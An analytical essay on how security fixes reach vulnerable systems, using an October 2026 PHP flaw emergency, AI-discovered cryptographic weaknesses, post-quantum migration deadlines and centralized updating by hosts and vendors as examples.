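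Rich regions also have many exposed systems. Censys (2026) found about 134,000 internet-exposed machines running industrial control systems, the equipment that operates factories and utilities. North America had 38% of them, Europe 32% and Asia 25%, which leaves about 5% for the rest of the world. Rich regions have more of this equipment overall, and Censys has since corrected some of the counts. The figures also don't measure how quickly owners in each region install fixes.

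### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites depend on PHP. In 2026, security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to an October report in The Next Web. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. They affected every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012. PHP's developers prepared fixes in secret and scheduled their release for October 21, while government agencies such as Germany's BSI planned their response.

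Attackers learned of the flaws before fixes were available. On October 17, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use them, and Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had found out (Tsai, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Another company's decoys caught an attempt about 16 hours before the fixes came out (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026).

PHP released the fixes at 14:00 UTC on October 21. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, had seen thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Japanese banks and airlines took services offline.

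PHP's developers fixed only the four newest branches of the language. Version 8.1 and older get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, so owners of those versions had to upgrade or rely on someone else's repair. Companies such as Cisco and Fortinet had to check whether their products contained the flaws, according to *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026). The security analyst Adrian Sanabria said PHP also runs inside 12-year-old home routers and office storage devices. The Censys tracker follows new installations by country, so aid donors could use it to see where fixes arrive last.

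Even so, the attackers achieved little. On October 22, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had seen no successful attack. By October 26, decoys run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, and 171 of those addresses were sending actual attack code, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys set up to make the attack easy. Nobody had reported mass exploitation. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement that an attack on a European government agency involved the flaws.

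According to Tsai's collection, the security company Dream later found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw in the servers' operating system.

The small number of victims probably has more to do with the difficulty of the attack than with quick installation of the fixes. The attack needs several requests to reach the same part of a server's memory, which is easy on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy website. The world may have been lucky that the flaws were so awkward to use. But the security company Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished attack that works on servers with ordinary settings, even under heavy use.

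### What the lag of open-weight models buys

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, much longer than the median of 32 days that Verizon reports for organizations to finish applying fixes. That seems to leave plenty of time, but Verizon's median excludes the organizations that never finish.

Suppose 100 devices follow Verizon's figures. The owners of 54 install the fix at a steady pace, and 27 of those devices have it after 32 days. The owners of the other 46 never install it.

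| When attackers have a working method | Devices still exposed | Still exposed if the maker updates half of all devices on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 99 | 49 |
| After 4 months | 50 | 25 |
| After 7 months | 47 | 23 |

If attackers have to wait for a better open-weight model, lengthening the wait from four months to seven protects about three more devices in a hundred. Having the maker update half of all devices protects another 24 or 25 in a hundred, and it helps even when attackers need only a day.

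The lag also doesn't matter for a flaw like the one in cPanel, which attackers could use as soon as they knew about it. It matters most while a flaw is secret, because attackers without a strong model may not find it. Most of the confirmed flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software by May were still unfixed. By AISI's estimate, an open-weight model as good at hacking should exist by now, so attackers can look for the flaws that remain.

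The lag between closed and open-weight models also helps with flaws that are hard to exploit, such as PHP2Shell. If a leading closed model could build an attack like Trail of Bits' in October 2026, an open-weight model might do it between February and May 2027. By then, at the patching pace Verizon reported, close to half of the affected servers would still lack the fix. The October emergency may therefore be followed by more attacks, from less skilled attackers and with much less publicity.

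### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

Sometimes the fix exists years before most people install it. Browsers, banks and software updates rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret over an open network and check each other's identity. A large quantum computer could break the types in common use, so the American standards agency NIST has published post-quantum standards based on different mathematics.

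On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call, according to *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026).

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave part of the reason in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half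 of 2027.

They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography. A provider with weaker safeguards could undo this, and the statement notes that there are laboratories outside the United States. If two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, a third may soon do the same.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms or said whether the findings weaken them or break them completely. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which online finance uses. The secrecy keeps the method from attackers, but it also prevents a bank with hundreds of systems from knowing which to switch first. In the PHP emergency, both owners and attackers knew exactly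 which versions needed replacing.

Separate research that Anthropic published the same week added to the confusion. It slightly weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards, although Anthropic says there is no practical way to break them. The NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM. Organizations might still have to replace their cryptography more than once, so being able to swap it easily may matter as much as which algorithm they choose.

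AI can also find weaknesses before they harm anyone. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no working system depended on. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said there could be no better time for AI to get good at this, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms. Early discovery helps with methods still under review, but every organization has to replace the ones it already uses.

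### Who will switch last

An encrypted connection uses the new standard only if both ends support it, so protection follows the weakest-link rule even though anyone can use the standard for free. If half of all websites and half of all visitors' devices have switched, and they connect at random, only a quarter of connections use the new standard. If 90% of each have switched, 81% do.

A few companies control one end of many connections. Apple, Google and Microsoft make widely used browsers and can update them automatically, while Amazon, Cloudflare and others handle traffic for many websites. Ordinary web browsing may therefore adopt fixes fairly quickly. Connections between pieces of equipment, such as the one between a pump and its control room, have no such company in between.

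The companies' own target is well ahead of most other deadlines. Google aims for 2029, and an executive order moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Chris Hickman, whose company sells tools for managing cryptography, told Otto the switch will be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organizations short of money and staff. Costa Rica, where most public institutions had no specialized security staff, fits that description. The NSA's instructions begin with an inventory of the cryptography in use, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). An institution without such staff may not get past that step.

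Some equipment can't switch to quantum-resistant encryption. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA warns devices people buy today may be impossible to secure later. The agency also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, presumably to read once they can. Switching in 2030 would not protect a message intercepted in 2026.

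If AISI's lag applied here, an open-weight model able to find the same weaknesses would appear between April and July 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own switch and up to three and a half years before the US government's deadline. This estimate is rough because AISI measured hacking tasks, not mathematics. Open-weight models could also take longer to catch up because the companies used models they hadn't released. A weakness may also fall far short of a usable attack.

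### One installer for many owners

The people who write a fix can sometimes install it too, or somebody else can do so for thousands of owners at once.

| Where the flawed code runs | Who installs the fix | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser or phone | The maker, automatically | The device is too old for updates |
| Site at a hosting company | The host, for all its customers | Some customers need an old version |
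| An organization's own server | Its staff | Few staff, or fear of breaking something |
| Router or storage device | The owner, once the maker has adapted the fix | The maker no longer supports it |

During the PHP emergency, the hosting company DreamHost applied the fixes across its whole network, so its customers didn't have to act. Other hosts could protect many sites the same way. Censys counted over 59 million WordPress sites at about 1 million internet addresses, or roughly 59 per address. Some of these addresses probably belong to companies that relay traffic, but many sites evidently share machines. A Kenyan clinic that uses an American host gets the fix on the same day as the host's American customers, whatever Kenya's government spends on security.

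Hosting many sites on one server also lets attackers gain more from one mistake. The cPanel flaw was dangerous because it gave an attacker control of a server and every site on it.

Filtering can protect sites that have not yet installed the fix. Cloudflare can inspect requests before they reach a website and block any that look like an attack. OffSeq found that one PHP2Shell tool was easy to recognize because it put its own name in every request. More skilled attackers leave out such labels, so filtering mostly gives administrators more time to update. When administrators looked for a setting that would keep them safe, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that only updating would protect them.

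Internet providers can do less, because encryption hides the contents of most web requests from them, but they can warn customers or disconnect vulnerable machines. Shadowserver, the nonprofit that Britain paid for threat reports, sends network owners lists of vulnerable machines. Its *CRITICAL* urges owners to check for intruders as well as fix the flaw, but the owners still have to do both.

Central installation is therefore a best-shot good only for the customers of the company that does it. No company installs updates on the 12-year-old router. Replacing such devices may be the only fix, and paying for replacements in poor countries would do more than funding another search for flaws.

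### The cost of haste

The attacks that led companies to go offline in October mostly did not happen. Suppose a bank loses $2 million for each day offline and a break-in would cost it $200 million. Closing for a day is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 1%. With hindsight the chance was probably much lower, but the bank could not know that on October 21, and the BSI had expected attackers to succeed much faster than they did. Sanabria hopes the alarm at least persuaded managers to pay for urgent repairs.

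Repeated alarms could make managers less willing to act. Two days after the emergency fixes, PHP warned of another flaw that could let attackers run code, according to The Hacker News (2026). It issued no emergency fix because the flaw affected only unusual setups, and instead told owners to turn off one feature. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's NCSC, similarly recommends a measured switch to post-quantum cryptography for most users and an urgent one for those with sensitive data or critical systems.

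Installing updates centrally makes a bad one more dangerous. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The update was meant to help detect attacks, not fix a flaw, but a faulty fix could spread the same way.

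Sending the update to 1% of the machines first would have crashed about 85,000. A company that updates 1% of its machines, waits two hours, then updates the rest still finishes well within the 23 hours that cPanel's users had. A hospital that installs its own fixes has no 1% to test on and may have only one copy of each system, so it has good reason to wait and see whether the fix breaks systems at other hospitals.
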